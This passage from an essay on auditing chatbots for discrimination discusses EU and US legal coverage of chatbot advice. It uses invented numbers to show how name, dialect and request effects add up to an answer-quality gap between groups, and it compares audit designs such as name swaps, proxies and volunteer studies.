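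Whether these laws cover a chatbot's advice depends on the trait. EU directives prohibit discrimination by race or ethnic origin in employment, education, and goods and services, and by sex in employment and in goods and services. They prohibit discrimination by age, religion, disability and sexual orientation only in employment (Xenidis, 2024). A chatbot is plausibly a service, so women and ethnic minorities have the best chance of bringing a claim over its answers. Discrimination law is technology-neutral and still applies to AI systems (Hacker, Engel and Mauer, 2023). Weerts and colleagues mention racist or sexist text from a language model as a possible form of less favorable treatment. A slightly lower salary figure in one private conversation is a less obvious case, and Hacker, Zuiderveen Borgesius and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Discrimination*, find that generative AI often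 fits poorly into existing legal categories.

Raman, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI*, find that laws written for AI are much less specific about fairness than about safety and security. A company may therefore choose its own fairness test. *Towards Effective Discrimination Testing for Generative AI* (2024) uses four case studies to show how a system that discriminates can pass a popular test that doesn't match what regulators want to prevent.

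The fifth premise therefore holds in the causal sense if the name affects the answer by suggesting a group. It holds in the legal sense for an employer that relies on the chatbot's answers, though in the United States this depends on the question of intent. For general advice to the public, it mostly fails under Title VII and is untested in Europe.

### Breaking down a gap

Even if every premise holds, a name swap estimates only the disparate treatment that works through names. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a chatbot gives good answers to users in group A less often than to users in group B, for three reasons:

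- The model sees a name in 15% of chats, and in those chats group A's names lower the rate of good answers by 2 points.
- Some users write in a dialect that lowers the rate by 4 points. It appears in 40% of group A's chats and 5% of group B's.
- Group A more often asks about subjects that the chatbot handles badly, which lowers its rate by another point.

| Source of the gap | Calculation | Points |
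| --- | --- | --- |
| Names | 15% × 2 | 0.3 |
| Dialect | (40% − 5%) × 4 | 1.4 |
| Different requests | | 1.0 |
| Total | | 2.7 |

A name swap measures the 2-point effect, which accounts for 0.3 points of the 2.7-point gap, or a ninth. If the company hid all names from the model, the gap would shrink only to 2.4 points.

Whether the dialect penalty is disparate treatment depends on its cause. If the model gives worse answers because it infers that the writer belongs to group A, it is treating the user differently because of group. If it processes the dialect less accurately, the 5% of group B who write that way face the same penalty, which is then closer to disparate impact. The different requests involve no unequal treatment, since anyone who asked about the same subjects would get the same answers.

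The share due to names depends on the product as well as the model. If ChatGPT were given account names and the 15% rose to 60%, names would contribute 1.2 points and the gap would grow to 3.6. The effect measured by a name swap would still be 2 points, because the model would react to names in the same way.

The gap can also disappear while the unequal treatment continues. If group A's requests were easier than group B's and this raised its success rate by 1.7 points, the increase would cancel the 1.7 points it loses through names and dialect. The company's records would show equal success rates, but a user in group A would still get a worse answer than a user in group B who asked the same thing.

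### The blind spot of name-based proxies

A company that wants to measure the full 2.7-point gap might estimate users' groups from their names, as analysts do with lending and tax records. Weighting each user by the probability of belonging to a group gives the right gap if the outcome depends on group only through the name. But if that were true here, the gap would be 0.3 points, and the name swap would already measure all of it. Like the swap, the weighted estimate is inaccurate when other cues matter.

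It doesn't miss the other cues completely, because names are correlated with group and therefore with dialect and requests. Take the earlier example of two equally common types of name, with group A making up 80% of users with the first type and 20% of users with the second. The penalty now falls on the first type of name, whoever has it, and is just large enough for names to contribute the same 0.3 points. Dialect and requests contribute 2.4 points, and within each group they don't vary with the type of name. The estimates are then

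- weighted estimate = 0.3 + 0.36 × 2.4 ≈ 1.2 points
- estimate from the slope = 0.3 ÷ 0.36 + 2.4 ≈ 3.2 points

The slope is the second method from Elzayn and colleagues' study of tax audits. The factor of 0.36 measures how well names separate the groups. If names separated them perfectly, the factor would be 1 and both estimates would be correct.

The true gap of 2.7 lies between the two estimates because both penalties hurt group A. If the chatbot penalized group A's names but group A's requests were easier, the true gap could lie outside that range. Even a narrow range wouldn't show what caused the gap, so proxies can complement a name swap but can't replace it.

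### Designs that reach the rest

An auditor can swap other cues besides names. Abeliuk and colleagues recommend testing cues both separately and in every combination. Suppose a chatbot gives good answers 90% of the time when a prompt has neither a group A name nor a group A dialect, 88% with only the name, 86% with only the dialect and 80% with both. The name then lowers the rate by 2 points in standard English but by 6 points in the dialect. If 40% of group A's chats are in the dialect, the name lowers the rate by 3.6 points on average, and a test that used only standard English would miss almost half of that drop.

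This design needs no information about any real user's group. But calculating that dialect contributes 1.4 points to the gap takes more than the design's results. It also requires data on how often each group writes in the dialect (the 40% and the 5%).

Auditors can also simulate whole accounts. Wang and colleagues tried three kinds of simulated user, and those with a written profile generally came closest to the variety of answers in real accounts, sometimes exceeding it. Because a simulation can match that variety without matching the answers themselves, they propose using data from real accounts to check and adjust the simulations.

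An auditor can also recruit people and ask them to report their own group. Wang and colleagues recruited equal numbers of Black women, Black men, white women and white men. Each participant's account contained the memory and settings its owner had built up, so the answers could reflect cues that no auditor would think to vary. The study compared accounts with the API, but the same design could compare groups if it included more people. With 400 Black and 400 white participants and one yes-or-no answer from each, an auditor could reliably detect only gaps of about 10 percentage points or more. Detecting a gap of 2.7 points would take about 5,500 people per group.

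Because everyone pastes the same prompt, this design leaves out differences in what people would have asked and the dialect they would have used. Participants could instead share their own recent chats, which would cover all three sources of the gap, but the researchers would then be storing each person's private conversations along with their race.

Public collections avoid that problem because the participants have already agreed to share their chats and traits, but the chats are not ordinary ones. According to Neplenbroek and colleagues, only 3,113 of PRISM's 8,011 conversations were unguided. In the rest, PRISM's researchers had asked people to discuss their values or something controversial. In the second collection Neplenbroek and colleagues used, most conversations began with a prepared message. The collections can show how an earlier conversation changes later advice, but they are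 a poor guide to what each group asks in daily life.

Finally, a company can apply proxies to its own records inside a secure system like Airbnb's or LinkedIn's. This method covers real requests from all its users, but the proxies introduce errors.

| Design | Sources of the gap it can reach | What someone has to store |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Name swap | names | test prompts |
| Swaps of several cues | names, and dialect if its use in each group is known | test prompts |
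| Volunteers with set prompts | names and other cues in their accounts | answers and reported group |
| Volunteers with their own chats | all three | private chats and reported group |
| Public collections | cues in earlier conversations | chats and traits already shared |
| Proxies in a secure system | all three together, with error | names, often addresses, and outcomes, at least for a time |

It is probably best to swap names and dialects in a wide range of requests, and also to measure the total gap in chats shared by a few thousand volunteers, which wouldn't require the company to label its other users. Subtracting the effects of the swapped cues from the total gap would show roughly how much comes from everything else.

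To subtract correctly, the auditor has to know how often names are visible, and outsiders depend on the company for that number. Raman and colleagues argue that companies that deploy general-purpose AI should disclose information about their users and about how they personalize answers. A good start would be for OpenAI to publish an up-to-date version of its 15% figure, broken down by type of request, which wouldn't reveal anything about individual users.
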